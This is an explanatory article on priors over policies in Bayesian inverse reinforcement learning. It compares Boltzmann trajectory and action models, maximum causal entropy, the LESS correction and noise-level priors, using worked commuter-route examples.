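# Priors over Policies for Inferring Goals from Imperfect Human Behaviour

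## What a prior over policies does in inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning is a set of methods for inferring what a person wants from what the person does. An observer records a series of choices, assumes that they serve some goal, and looks for the goal that best explains them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer states the goal as a number, the reward, and a program learns by trial and error to maximise it. Stating the reward is easy for chess, where a win can count 1 and a loss −1, but much harder for a robot that is supposed to scramble an egg. Rawat and Rust (2026) use the egg example in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to explain why one would want to learn the reward from people instead.

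Barnes and colleagues (2024) used inverse reinforcement learning to model route choice, in the largest real-world application they know of. They fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, representing how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on that function improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

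Several fields arrived at the problem separately. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) traces the machine-learning version to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell, and notes that control engineers had worked on essentially the same problem since Rudolf Kalman's 1964 paper. Economists study a closely related problem, dynamic discrete choice, in which they estimate preferences from choices made over time.

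All of these fields face the difficulty that people do not always do what best serves their goals. Someone who walks the longer road home may like that road or may never have noticed the shorter one, and an observer sees the same walk in both cases. To infer the goal, the observer needs an account of how a person with a given goal is likely to behave, including mistakes. A prior over policies is a general way to write down this account. For each possible goal, it assigns a probability to every way a person with that goal might behave.

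### States, policies and returns

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of a task that unfolds in steps. For a woman walking to work, the *state* is the corner where she stands, and the *actions* are the streets she can turn into. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after each action, so the model can include a slow light that delays her on some mornings. The *reward* is a number for each state and action, here perhaps minus the minutes spent, plus a bonus for walking through the park. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how she got there.

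A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, part of a policy might be "at the church, turn left nine times in ten." A *trajectory* is one sequence of states and actions that actually occurs, such as Tuesday's walk. Its total reward is the sum of the rewards along it, usually with later rewards counting a little less. The *return* of a policy, J(π), is the total reward a person following it would get on average. An optimal policy has the highest possible return.

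Bayes' rule turns a belief held before an observation (the prior) into a belief held after it (the posterior). The prior probability of each hypothesis is multiplied by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Suppose the chance of rain this morning is 30 per cent, and a colleague comes in with a wet umbrella 80 per cent of the time when it rains and 10 per cent of the time when it does not. Seeing the wet umbrella raises the probability of rain to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07), or about 77 per cent. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the unknown is a reward function and the evidence is a record of choices.

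A distribution over rewards is more useful here than a single best guess because the observed behaviour rarely identifies a single reward function. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, describe the problem as ill-posed because the same behaviour may be optimal for infinitely many reward functions.

### What happens if people never err

The simplest account of behaviour assumes that the person always chooses optimally. According to Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, the typical assumption is still that the demonstrator's policy is optimal under the true reward. Inference then means keeping every reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour exactly optimal and discarding the rest.

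If we assume that people act optimally, a single mistake can rule out their true reward. Suppose a woman prefers the park road to the main road and takes it on 199 mornings out of 200. On the remaining morning she is distracted and takes the main road. Under any reward that ranks the park road higher, an optimal walker takes the main road with probability zero. The probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities for each morning, so it is also zero. Her true reward is therefore permanently ruled out, however plausible it was at the start and however many mornings support it. Rewards that rank the main road higher are ruled out too, since they give probability zero to the other 199 mornings.

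The only rewards left are those under which the two roads are exactly equal, so neither choice is a mistake. But such a tie is useless as a description of what she wants. Kim and colleagues warn about degenerate solutions of this kind, the simplest of which is a reward that is the same everywhere. If the observer's prior over rewards gives exact ties zero probability, these rewards are ruled out too, and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero.

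Rawat and Rust describe the same failure from the economists' side. A unique optimal policy is generally deterministic, with one action per state, but in real data people in the same recorded state do different things. Economists usually explain this by assuming that the person sees something the observer does not, rather than that she made an error. Perhaps there were roadworks by the park that morning, so her choice was optimal given what she knew and looks random only to the observer. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning has more often attributed the variation to imperfect choice. The two explanations can give the same choice probabilities but differ on whether taking the main road was a mistake, which matters to anyone who plans to help her avoid mistakes.

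### Averaging over policies

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the general form of the inference. They suppose that a reward r comes from one distribution, and that the person's policy π then comes from a second distribution which may depend on r. This second distribution, P(π|r), is the prior over policies. The person follows the policy, and the observer sees the states s₁, …, s_T and the actions a₁, …, a_T. Up to a factor that is the same for all rewards, the probability of the data D given a reward is

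P(D | r) ∝ Σ_π P(π | r) × [π(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_T|s_T)],

with an integral in place of the sum when there is a continuum of policies. This quantity is the *marginal likelihood*. In words: take one policy, multiply together the probabilities it gives to the actions that the person took, do the same for every other policy, and average the results, weighting each policy by how likely a person with reward r is to have it. Multiplying by the prior probability of r and rescaling gives the posterior over rewards.

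The product over steps is taken inside the average over policies, because the person keeps one policy from step to step. Suppose that the prior over a man's policies for cloudy mornings gives probability one half to always taking his umbrella and one half to never taking it. The probability that he takes it on three cloudy mornings in a row is then one half. An observer who averaged first, and gave each morning a separate probability of one half, would get one eighth. Taking the product first allows for *systematic error*, a mistake that a person repeats because it is part of the policy, whereas averaging first treats each mistake as independent.

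Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis show why the formula can omit the transition probabilities, even though the walk depended on them. The full probability of a trajectory under a policy is the product of the probability π(aₜ|sₜ) of each action and the probability of each state given the previous state and action. The state probabilities don't depend on the policy or the reward, so they factor out of the average and cancel between the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule. A red light at the second crossing is therefore not evidence about whether the woman likes the park.

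The observer still needs the transitions to work out which policies would serve a given reward well, and the prior over policies usually depends on that. The cancellation also assumes that the observer knows how the environment behaves. When economists estimate the transitions and the reward together, the state factors carry information about the unknowns, so Rawat and Rust keep them in what they call the full likelihood. A further condition is that actions depend only on the current state. A walker who alternates between two roads violates this condition unless the state includes yesterday's road.

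Familiar models are special cases of the formula. For an optimal agent, P(π|r) puts all its mass on the optimal policy for r (with some rule for ties), so the average has one term and the result is the brittle inference of the 200 mornings. A softmax agent picks actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their value. Inference under this model is less brittle, because every action has some chance. The *inverse temperature* β sets how strongly higher value raises that chance. At 0 the person chooses at random, and at very large β she is nearly optimal. Bajgar and colleagues use this model with β given in advance. Each reward then still determines exactly one policy, so there is nothing to average over. The person makes random errors, but the reward fixes the policy that produces them, so an observer who knew the reward could watch her for a year and learn nothing new about how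 she will choose tomorrow.

Spreading the mass over many policies removes that restriction but requires specifying how to spread it. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis did not fix a general form, but for their experiments they chose softmax policies whose inverse temperature the observer did not know. They simulated imperfect demonstrators in randomly generated decision problems and mazes, inferred the reward, and computed the best policy for it. With the simpler of their two sampling methods, that policy consistently outperformed the demonstrator on the demonstrator's own reward. Modelling error is attractive because a learner that can tell the goal from the lapses need not copy the lapses. However, the demonstrators were themselves softmax agents, so the experiments show what the method achieves when its model of error has the right form, and provide no evidence about people.

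### Rewards, policies and trajectories

A prior over rewards, P(r), is easily confused with a prior over policies, P(π|r). The first describes which goals people are likely to have, and could encode, for example, that most people dislike long walks. The second describes how people are likely to act given a goal, so it can account for forgetfulness, habit and bad planning. An observer who starts out neutral about goals can still reach strong conclusions from a few choices, because the policy prior determines how much each choice counts as evidence.

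A distribution over trajectories, P(τ|r), describes what will happen on a single occasion. Any prior over policies implies such a distribution, since we can draw a policy and let the person follow it, but different priors can imply the same distribution. Suppose the man with the umbrella is equally likely to be someone who always takes it on cloudy mornings or someone who never does, while another man tosses a coin each cloudy morning. On any one cloudy morning, each has a one-half chance of carrying an umbrella. The chance of carrying it on three cloudy mornings in a row is one half for the first man and one eighth for the second. A model can therefore be right about single occasions and badly wrong about repeated ones.

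Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis make a similar criticism of the first Bayesian treatment of the problem, by Ramachandran and Amir (2007). As they read it, the method multiplies the reward prior by an exponential of the summed values of the observed actions and leaves the distribution over policies implicit. They call the choice ad hoc and think it is probably the weakest point of the approach.

### Two routes to work

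A small example shows how much depends on the prior over policies. A person can walk to work by route A or route B. Every morning starts from the same state, both routes always lead to the office, and nothing that happens on one day changes the options on the next. One of the routes earns more reward. The *scaled gap*, which is the difference in reward multiplied by β, is 4. For example, the better route might save ten minutes with β at 0.4 per minute, or one minute with β at 4 per minute. The observer watches for four days, and the person takes route A each time.

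Suppose first that the observer knows that B is the better route, so the person has made the same mistake four days running. The observer now has to predict what the person will do on day five.

Now suppose that the observer initially thinks A and B equally likely to be the better route. How strongly do the four days favour "A is better"?

Both questions come down to the marginal likelihood. With a single state and two actions, a policy is one number, the probability q of taking route A on any given morning, and a prior over policies is a distribution for q under each hypothesis about which route is better. Four days of A have probability q⁴ under a given policy. Write E[q⁴ | B better] for the average of q⁴ over the policies of a person for whom B is better, and likewise for the other cases. The probability of route A on day five is then

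E[q⁵ | B better] / E[q⁴ | B better],

and the odds that the four days give in favour of A being the better route are

E[q⁴ | A better] / E[q⁴ | B better].

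## Boltzmann models of trajectories and of single actions

To answer the two questions about the commuter, the observer needs the probability q that the person takes route A on a given morning, under each hypothesis about which route is better. Researchers most often compute q with an exponential rule, which makes the probability of an option proportional to exp(β × reward). People who choose this way are called "Boltzmann rational", after the Boltzmann distribution in physics, which relates a state's probability to its energy by a formula of the same form. The name covers two models that are easy to confuse. The trajectory model applies the rule to whole courses of events, and the action model applies it to the choices available at a single moment.

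### Two formulas with one name

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, write the trajectory model as

P(τ | r) ∝ exp(β × Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)),

where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With β at 1, a walk whose total reward is 2 higher than another's is e², or about 7.4, times as probable.

The action model comes from Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the notation used here, the version that Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give is

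P(a | s, r) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b)).

Q*(s, a) is the total reward a person can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. Suppose that turning left at the church takes her to a corner in three minutes, and the fastest route from there to the office takes seven. If reward is minus the minutes spent, Q* for turning left is −10, even if another route from that corner takes half an hour. The probability of a record is the product of the probabilities of the observed actions, each given its state. The observed state–action pairs need not form a complete walk, so an observer who sees her at only two corners can still use those observations.

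There is something odd about the person in the action model. She may err at every step, yet she values each action as if she would never err again. The trajectory model has its own counterpart to Q*, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define by a pair of equations. With β written out (they fold it into the scale of the reward), these are

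V_soft(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(β Q_soft(s, a)),

Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V_soft(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. One solves them backwards from the last step. The ordinary Q* obeys the same second equation, except that the value of the next state is the largest Q* available there. The soft value replaces this maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. It is never smaller than the maximum, and it exceeds the maximum by more when several actions are nearly as good as the best. The person then takes action a with probability exp(β(Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s))).

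### Three equally good paths

Suppose the woman can turn left or right at the church. The left turn leads to one street, which ends at the office. The right turn leads to a corner by the bank, where she can choose between two streets to the office. All three paths take ten minutes, so we can set the reward of each to 0, since adding the same constant to every path's reward doesn't change the choice probabilities. We also set β to 1 and ignore discounting.

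In the action model, left and right have the same Q*, so she turns each way half the time. She also chooses evenly between the two paths at the bank, so the three paths have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. In the trajectory model, the three paths have equal reward, so each has probability 1/3 and she turns right two-thirds of the time. Soft values give the same result. The bank corner has soft value log 2, so the right turn has weight e^(log 2) = 2, while the left turn has weight 1.

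The two models also lead to different inferences. If the woman turns right exactly half the time, an observer using the action model concludes that she likes the two sides equally, while one using the trajectory model concludes that she prefers the left path by 0.69 units of reward, because that preference would offset the extra street on the right.

Suppose instead that one of the two streets at the bank is worse, with a scaled gap of 4. If she turns right, she will take the bad street by mistake about 1.8 per cent of the time. A person who knew this about herself might turn left to be safe. The action model still gives each turn a probability of one half, because Q* is calculated as if she will make no mistake at the bank. The trajectory model gives the right turn slightly more, 0.505. In Gleave and Toyer's description of this model, the person maximises her return plus a bonus for randomising.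 Here the mistakes lower her return by 0.072 on average, while the bonus adds 0.090. Neither model represents people as avoiding places where they tend to make mistakes, although real people with a weakness for a particular shop or pub often avoid it.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse Boltzmann-rational policies and maximal-causal-entropy policies as separate models of behaviour. Laidlaw and Dragan instead use "Boltzmann rationality" for the trajectory formula. A reader therefore cannot tell from the name alone which conclusions about reward follow from the same data.

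### Why past actions carry no information

The trajectory model describes someone who follows one fixed policy and makes a fresh random choice at each step, although it seems to describe someone who picks a whole trajectory at once, which might tie her later actions to her earlier ones.

To see this, assume first that each action leads to exactly one next state, and leave out discounting. Let Z(s) be the sum of exp(β × remaining reward) over every way of finishing the task from state s. Suppose that the woman has reached s by some history h, along which she has collected total reward R. All the trajectories that start with h have a combined weight of exp(βR) × Z(s). Those in which she next takes action a, which leads to s′, have a combined weight of exp(βR) × exp(β r(s, a)) × Z(s′). Dividing gives the probability of the action given everything that came before:

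P(a | h, s) = exp(β r(s, a)) × Z(s′) / Z(s).

The factor exp(βR), the only term that depended on the history, has cancelled. The remaining expression depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the number of steps remaining, so it is a policy. Since (1/β) log Z(s) is the soft value of s, this policy is the soft policy defined above, which the literature calls the *maximum-entropy policy*.

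Laidlaw and Dragan conclude that an observer who knows the reward, β and the current state cannot predict the person's next action any better by also knowing her past actions. In this respect the trajectory model is like the action model with a known β, because in both models each reward leaves only one policy to average over.

With discounting, the history still cancels, but a reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ in the trajectory formula, so the effective inverse temperature at that step is βγᵗ. Taken literally, the formula describes a person whose actions become more random over time. Gleave and Toyer avoid this by keeping β constant and raising the probability of the action at step t to the power γᵗ, but the resulting trajectory "probabilities" no longer add up to one.

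The independence holds only for a given reward. An observer who is unsure of the reward can use a person's past actions to predict her next ones, but only by inferring her goals from them. If she does the same thing every day, he can explain the repetition only by supposing that she wants it. Laidlaw and Dragan illustrate the problem with a simulated agent that walks back and forth between a basket and an apple tree with an obstacle in the way. Both ways round the obstacle are equally good, so the trajectory model gives the same prediction for the tenth trip as for the first, however often the agent has gone round to the right. Citing work in behavioural psychology on how consistent people are over time, they designed the Boltzmann policy distribution to allow for this consistency by applying the exponential rule to policies.

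### When the environment is random

The derivation assumed that each action has one certain outcome. If outcomes are random, a natural extension is to multiply the weight of each trajectory by the probabilities of the transitions along it. Gleave and Toyer show a problem with this extension, using an example they simplify from Brian Ziebart's thesis. A person can take a sure path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a disaster worth −100.

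Let β be 1 and ignore discounting again. The sure path has weight e, or 2.72. The shortcut has weight e/2, or 1.36, with a lucky outcome and e^−100/2, which is practically zero, with an unlucky one. After rescaling, the person takes the sure path two times in three, takes the shortcut one time in three, and always gets lucky. No one could behave like this, because anyone who takes the shortcut a third of the time will be unlucky one time in six. The exponential weighting implies that the person can control the coin toss. Gleave and Toyer point out that if delay reduced the goal's value enough, the formula would even make the shortcut her most likely choice, although the sure path always has the higher expected return.

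Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in 2008 and repaired this fault in 2010 with *maximum causal entropy*. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. The entropy of whole trajectories comes partly from the person's choices and partly from the randomness of the environment, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Causal entropy counts only the randomness of each action given the state in which the person takes it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the change as removing a "bonus entropy" that would otherwise reward policies for heading into the most unpredictable parts of the environment. More formally, any behaviour possible in a given environment must factor into the fixed transition probabilities and a policy, but *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework*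 (2024) notes that the maximum-entropy distribution over paths may not.

The solution to the repaired problem is the pair of soft-value equations, in which the person averages over what might happen next before exponentiating. The shortcut is then worth (1 − 100)/2 = −49.5 and the sure path is worth 1, so she takes the shortcut with probability e^−50.5, about 1 in 10²².

This difference affects inference. Suppose the observer sees her take the shortcut once and wonders whether she minds the disaster. If she is indifferent between the disaster and the goal, both versions give the shortcut probability one half. Seeing the shortcut once therefore multiplies the odds that she is indifferent by 1.5 under the plain formula and by more than 10²¹ under maximum causal entropy.

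The two versions coincide in deterministic environments, but in a random environment the plain trajectory formula does not describe a policy that anyone could follow. Laidlaw and Dragan equate the trajectory formula with the maximum-entropy policy without stating that the environment must be deterministic. Their independence result still holds, because the history cancels in both versions.

### Where the exponential comes from

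Three lines of argument lead to the exponential rule, and they differ in what they claim about people.

The oldest is a theory of choice that the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) summarises it as follows. Each option has a positive desirability, and a person picks an option with probability equal to its desirability divided by the total for all options. The ratio between the probabilities of two options therefore doesn't depend on which other options are available. If someone picks tea over coffee two times in three, they should still pick tea twice as often as coffee when juice is added to the menu. The exponential comes from a further assumption, not required by Luce's axiom, that desirability is the exponential of reward. This keeps desirability positive even when rewards are negative, and ensures that adding the same amount to every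 reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

Economists can derive the rule from random utility. Suppose a person always takes the option with the highest utility, but each option's utility is its reward plus a random amount hidden from the observer. If these amounts are independent across options and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve used to model extreme values), the exponential rule gives her exact choice probabilities. A large β then means that the hidden amounts vary little. On this account the person never errs, like the commuter who knew about the roadworks.

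The third argument assumes that the observer knows only certain averages of the person's behaviour, such as how many minutes she walks and how many of those she spends in the park. Many distributions over trajectories match these averages. Under the principle of maximum entropy, he adopts the most spread-out one. In a deterministic environment, this distribution gives each trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its minutes walked and minutes in the park, and he can read the weights as her reward. Gleave and Toyer use game theory to justify this choice. If an adversary may pick the true distribution from all those that match the averages, the maximum-entropy distribution minimises the observer's expected loss, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability he gave to what happened.

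This argument gives an observer who knows only averages a good reason for caution. It is weaker support for the rule as a description of people, because an observer often knows more than averages, such as that people have habits. The argument also supports the soft value and does not carry over to the action model with Q*. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis note that Ramachandran and Amir had suggested justifying their formula by maximum entropy, but that the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues does not use the value function in that way.

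### Near-duplicate options

The exponential rule inherits a well-known weakness of Luce's axiom. Suppose a person can go left or right around an obstacle and both paths are equally good, so each has probability one half. If the right side instead has three nearly identical paths, all four paths get equal probability, and the probability of going left falls to one quarter, although the person has no new reason to go right.

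This happened with the three paths to the office, where a second street beyond the bank raised the chance of turning right from one half to two thirds. The action model was unaffected because the larger of two equal numbers is the same as either of them, so duplicates further down the road make no difference. But duplicates at the current state do change its predictions. If the observer's map lists the two pavements of the right-hand street as separate actions at the church, her chance of turning left drops to one third.

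Bobu and colleagues point out that the trouble is worse for physical movement. Luce had distinct options in mind, whereas a walker or a robot arm has a continuum of possible trajectories, crowded in some regions and sparse in others. Their correction, LESS (for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections"), divides the weight of each trajectory by the amount of company it has:

p(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)) / ∫ similarity(τ, τ′) dτ′.

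The similarity of two trajectories falls along a bell curve as the difference between their features, such as length or distance from an obstacle, increases. Three near-copies on the right each have a divisor of about 3, so together they count roughly as one option. The width of the bell curve determines which trajectories count as copies, and Bobu and colleagues fit it automatically to a sample of trajectories.

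They tested the idea on 80 people recruited online, three of whom failed an attention check. Each participant saw a grid with an obstacle and picked a path. In the first group, which saw one good path on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. The second group, of 37 people, saw the same left path and three similar paths on the right. From the first group's choices, the trajectory model predicts that 23 per cent of the second group will go left, while LESS predicts no change from 47.5 per cent. The observed share was 41 per cent, which differed significantly from the trajectory model's prediction but not from that of LESS.

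This is fair evidence that people do not treat every path as a separate option. It is weaker evidence for LESS, since 41 per cent of 37 people is only 15, and a moderate error could easily go undetected in a sample that small. Participants also favoured one of the three right-hand paths over the others, which neither model predicted.

Without the correction, an observer learns too little from a demonstration surrounded by many similar trajectories, because the trajectory model gives it a low probability even under the true reward. The observer also learns too much from a demonstration in a sparse region. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, Bobu and colleagues found that each model recovered the reward better when the demonstrator followed that same model. The simulations therefore favour LESS only to the extent that people behave as it predicts.

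Bobu and colleagues also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for instance to keep it away from a laptop. Nobody can list every trajectory such an arm could take, so the observer has to use a sample, and its conclusions can depend on which trajectories the sample contains. In the laptop task, when samples held 100 trajectories or fewer, conclusions from a single demonstration varied less between samples with LESS than with the standard Boltzmann model. The difference disappeared at 300 or more, and LESS was the less consistent model when all 12 demonstrations were pooled. These results don't measure accuracy, because nobody knew the participants' true rewards.

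### The errors these models assume, and the two routes

In both Boltzmann models, a mistake is less likely the more reward it loses. With two options, the odds of choosing the worse one fall by a factor of e for each unit increase in the scaled gap. The chance of a mistake is 27 per cent at a scaled gap of 1, 1.8 per cent at 4 and 0.03 per cent at 8. Only the difference in reward matters, so if reward is minus the minutes spent, wasting a minute is as likely on a five-minute walk as on a six-hour hike.

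In other models of error, the probability of a mistake does not depend on how bad it is. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give every optimal action in a state one probability and every other action another, typically lower, probability. An hour's detour is then as likely as a minute's. They chose this form because it is simple and makes their analysis easier. The exponential rule is more plausible here, since people tend to notice an hour's detour.

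Both Boltzmann models also assume that mistakes at different steps are independent, given the reward and the state, so they cannot represent systematic errors such as habits. For example, they treat a mistake that someone repeats four times as four separate accidents.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how well this matches people. Brown and Niekum call the action model an effective model of human behaviour, and cite studies that used it to learn from human demonstrations or predict human actions. Skalse and Abate say that the standard models are misspecified in most applications and that human data differ observably from data simulated under them. Their theorems address how much error the inference can tolerate. Both views may be right, because a model can predict single actions well and still be wrong about how a person's actions are related over time.

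For the commuter, the trajectory and action models agree, because either route leads to the same office and the same choice the next morning. With a scaled gap of 4, the probability of taking the worse route is

q = 1 / (1 + e⁴) = 1 / 55.6 ≈ 0.018.

Suppose first that the observer knows that B is better and has seen the person take A four times. Only one policy is possible, so the average of q⁵ is q⁵, the average of q⁴ is q⁴, and their ratio is q. The predicted chance of route A on day five is therefore 0.018, the same as on day one. Those four choices of A had a probability of about 1 in 9.6 million under the model, but they don't change the observer's forecast. Laidlaw and Dragan make the same point using a version of this example with three routes.

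Now suppose the observer does not know which route is better. Each morning on route A multiplies the odds that A is better by 0.982/0.018, which is e⁴, or about 54.6. Four mornings multiply them by e¹⁶, about 8.9 million. Even an observer who began 99.9 per cent sure that B was better would favour A by 3 to 1 after two mornings. After four, he is almost certain that the person prefers A, although he has learned nothing about her habits from the same walks.

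The rule avoids the brittleness of assuming perfect optimality. A morning on route B divides the odds by 54.6, so a single lapse cancels one ordinary morning, and taking the park road 199 times out of 200, as the woman did, gives the same odds as taking it 198 times with no lapses. But this means that only the difference between the two counts matters. A person who took route A on 104 mornings and route B on 100 would also give odds of 8.9 million to one in favour of A. Someone with a scaled gap of 4 should take the better route about 98 times in 100, so such an even split is extremely improbable whichever route is better. The observer is still almost certain that A is better, because he fixed β in advance and cannot conclude that the person hardly cares which route she takes.

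## When the person's noise level is unknown

Someone who takes route A on 104 mornings and route B on 100 probably doesn't care much which way she walks. The observer can reach this conclusion if he treats β as a second unknown instead of fixing it in advance. He keeps the softmax form, so a reward and a value of β together still determine one policy, but he spreads his belief over many values of β. The marginal likelihood of a reward r becomes

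P(D | r) = ∫ p(β) × [π_β(a₁|s₁) × … × π_β(a_T|s_T)] dβ,

where p(β) is the prior on the inverse temperature and π_β is the softmax policy for r at that β. Because the person keeps the same β from day to day, her past choices now help to predict her future ones even when the observer knows her reward.

### Two possible noise levels

Suppose the difference in reward between the commuter's routes stays the same, but β is equally likely to be the value used so far or one eighth of it. The scaled gap is then either 4 or 0.5. She takes the worse route with probability 0.018 if the gap is 4, and with probability 0.378 if it is 0.5.

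If the observer knows that B is better, his forecast for the first morning is the average of these two numbers, 0.20. Then she takes A four times. That record is about 194,000 times as probable at a gap of 0.5 as at a gap of 4, so he becomes almost certain that her choices are noisy. His forecast of route A for day five rises to

(0.378⁵ + 0.018⁵) / (0.378⁴ + 0.018⁴) ≈ 0.38.

If he does not know which route is better, the odds in favour of A after the same four mornings are

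(0.622⁴ + 0.982⁴) / (0.378⁴ + 0.018⁴) ≈ 53.

The next table gives the odds in favour of "A is better" for three records, under each fixed gap and under the prior that allows both.

| Record | Gap fixed at 0.5 | Gap fixed at 4 | Either gap, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on 4 mornings, B on none | 7.4 | 8.9 million | 53 |
| A on 3 mornings, B on 1 | 2.7 | 2,981 | 3.2 |
| A on 104 mornings, B on 100 | 7.4 | 8.9 million | 7.4 |

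Unlike an observer with a fixed gap, an observer who is unsure of β draws a stronger conclusion from four consistent mornings than from 204 mixed ones, because he also learns from the mixed record that she is noisy.

His forecast of 0.38 is as high as it can go with these two gaps. No prior on nonnegative values of β could take it above one half, because the forecast is an average over those values and at each of them the chance of taking the worse route is at most one half. If an observer knows that B is better and watches her take A every day for a year, he can conclude that she chooses nearly at random, but not that she is consistently wrong. Negative values of β would allow forecasts above one half, but they describe a person who is drawn to worse options everywhere, and more strongly the worse they are. That is a poor description of someone who has got used to one street.

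When the observer does not know which route is better, the same limitation makes him overconfident. In the long run, each further morning on A multiplies the odds that A is better by about 2.6 (0.982/0.378). Ten mornings give odds of about 14,000 to one, and the odds grow without limit. He will still mistake a firm habit for a preference, though more slowly than an observer who fixed the gap at 4.

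### Sampling rewards and noise levels together

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis gave β a Gamma(1,1) prior, which has density e^−β, a mean of 1, and 95 per cent of its probability below 3. If the commuter's better route earned one unit more than the other, the predicted probability of a mistake under this prior would rise from 0.31 on the first morning to 0.43 after four mistakes, and the odds that A is better would be about 15 to 1.

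They also needed a prior on rewards. In their model each reward is 1 or 0, with an unknown probability of being 1, and a Beta(1,1) prior makes every value of that probability equally likely. The fixed range matters because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the softmax probabilities unchanged, so an observer can infer only the product of β and the reward scale from behaviour. Estimating β separately requires another source for the reward scale, which here is the prior.

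The integral over β has no simple formula in realistic problems, so Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis approximate the posterior with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which moves through combinations of reward and β. At each step, the program draws a candidate reward and β from their priors. It solves the decision problem for that reward to find Q*, turns Q* and β into a softmax policy, and multiplies the probabilities this policy gives to the observed actions to get the candidate's likelihood. If this likelihood is higher than that of the current combination, the program moves to the candidate. If it is lower, the program moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the candidate's likelihood to the current one, and otherwise counts the current combination again. Over many steps, the share of steps spent at each combination approaches its posterior probability.

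For the commuter's four mornings on A, suppose the walk is currently at "A is better, gap 0.5", which has likelihood 0.150. The program always accepts the candidate "A is better, gap 4", because it has a higher likelihood, 0.930. It accepts "B is better, gap 0.5", whose likelihood is 0.020, about one time in seven. It almost never accepts "B is better, gap 4", whose likelihood is one in ten million.

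The algorithm listing also divides each likelihood by the prior density, which conflicts with the derivation in the text. The candidates already come from the prior, so this division would cancel the prior out of the answer. It looks like a misprint, but it would mislead anyone who implemented the listing.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested the methods on 100 random environments of each kind. In the random decision problems, each of four actions leads to a different, possibly overlapping, quarter of the states. In the mazes, a move succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise takes the agent to a random neighbouring square. They drew 10,000 samples per run and used 2,000 steps as burn-in to reduce the influence of the walk's starting point. They scored each policy by its loss, which is how much less value it achieves than the optimal policy for the demonstrator's true reward, summed over all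 states.

The learner outperformed the demonstrator even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. Three earlier methods, including Ramachandran and Amir's, did not improve on the demonstrator on average. Longer demonstrations helped the new samplers more than the older methods.

The comparison favours the learner partly because the demonstrators fit the model. It also pits a demonstrator who chose noisily against a greedy learner, whose policy always took the action that looked best under the inferred reward. Anyone who knew the true reward could beat such a noisy demonstrator, so the result means that errors in the inferred reward reduced performance less than the demonstrator's noise did. When Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis used policies that were not greedy, the results were generally worse. They did not run their sampler with β fixed, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the prior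 on β.

### Learning the noise level from several people or tasks

A Gamma(1,1) prior is only a guess about how noisy people are. An observer who has watched many commuters can replace the guess with what he has learned from them. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) sets this up as a hierarchy called a multitask reward–policy prior. Each demonstration has its own reward and its own β, drawn from unknown distributions of rewards and of β across the population. The demonstrations may come from one person doing several tasks or from several people who want different things from the same task.

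If twenty other commuters each keep almost entirely to one route, the observer learns that β is usually high in this population. He then draws a stronger conclusion from a newcomer's four mornings on A than he would if he hadn't seen the others. If the others switch back and forth, he draws a weaker one.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's simplest algorithm draws many guesses about the population and, for each guess, a reward function and a β for every task. It weights each guess by the product of the likelihoods of the demonstrations, then estimates the reward for a task as the weighted average over all guesses. They also changed the reward prior to a Dirichlet distribution, so each reward function sums to one over the states. This fixes the scale of the rewards and separates them more clearly from β.

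In one experiment, they divided ten demonstrations among one, two, five or ten versions of a simple task whose states form a chain. The hierarchical model's advantage over a learner that only imitated the demonstrator grew with the number of versions. In another experiment, softmax demonstrators with β between 2 and 8 each gave one 50-step demonstration in a random decision problem. The hierarchical model recovered better policies than the original sampler, which assumed that all the demonstrations shared a single reward. The original sampler's performance slowly worsened as the number of tasks rose.

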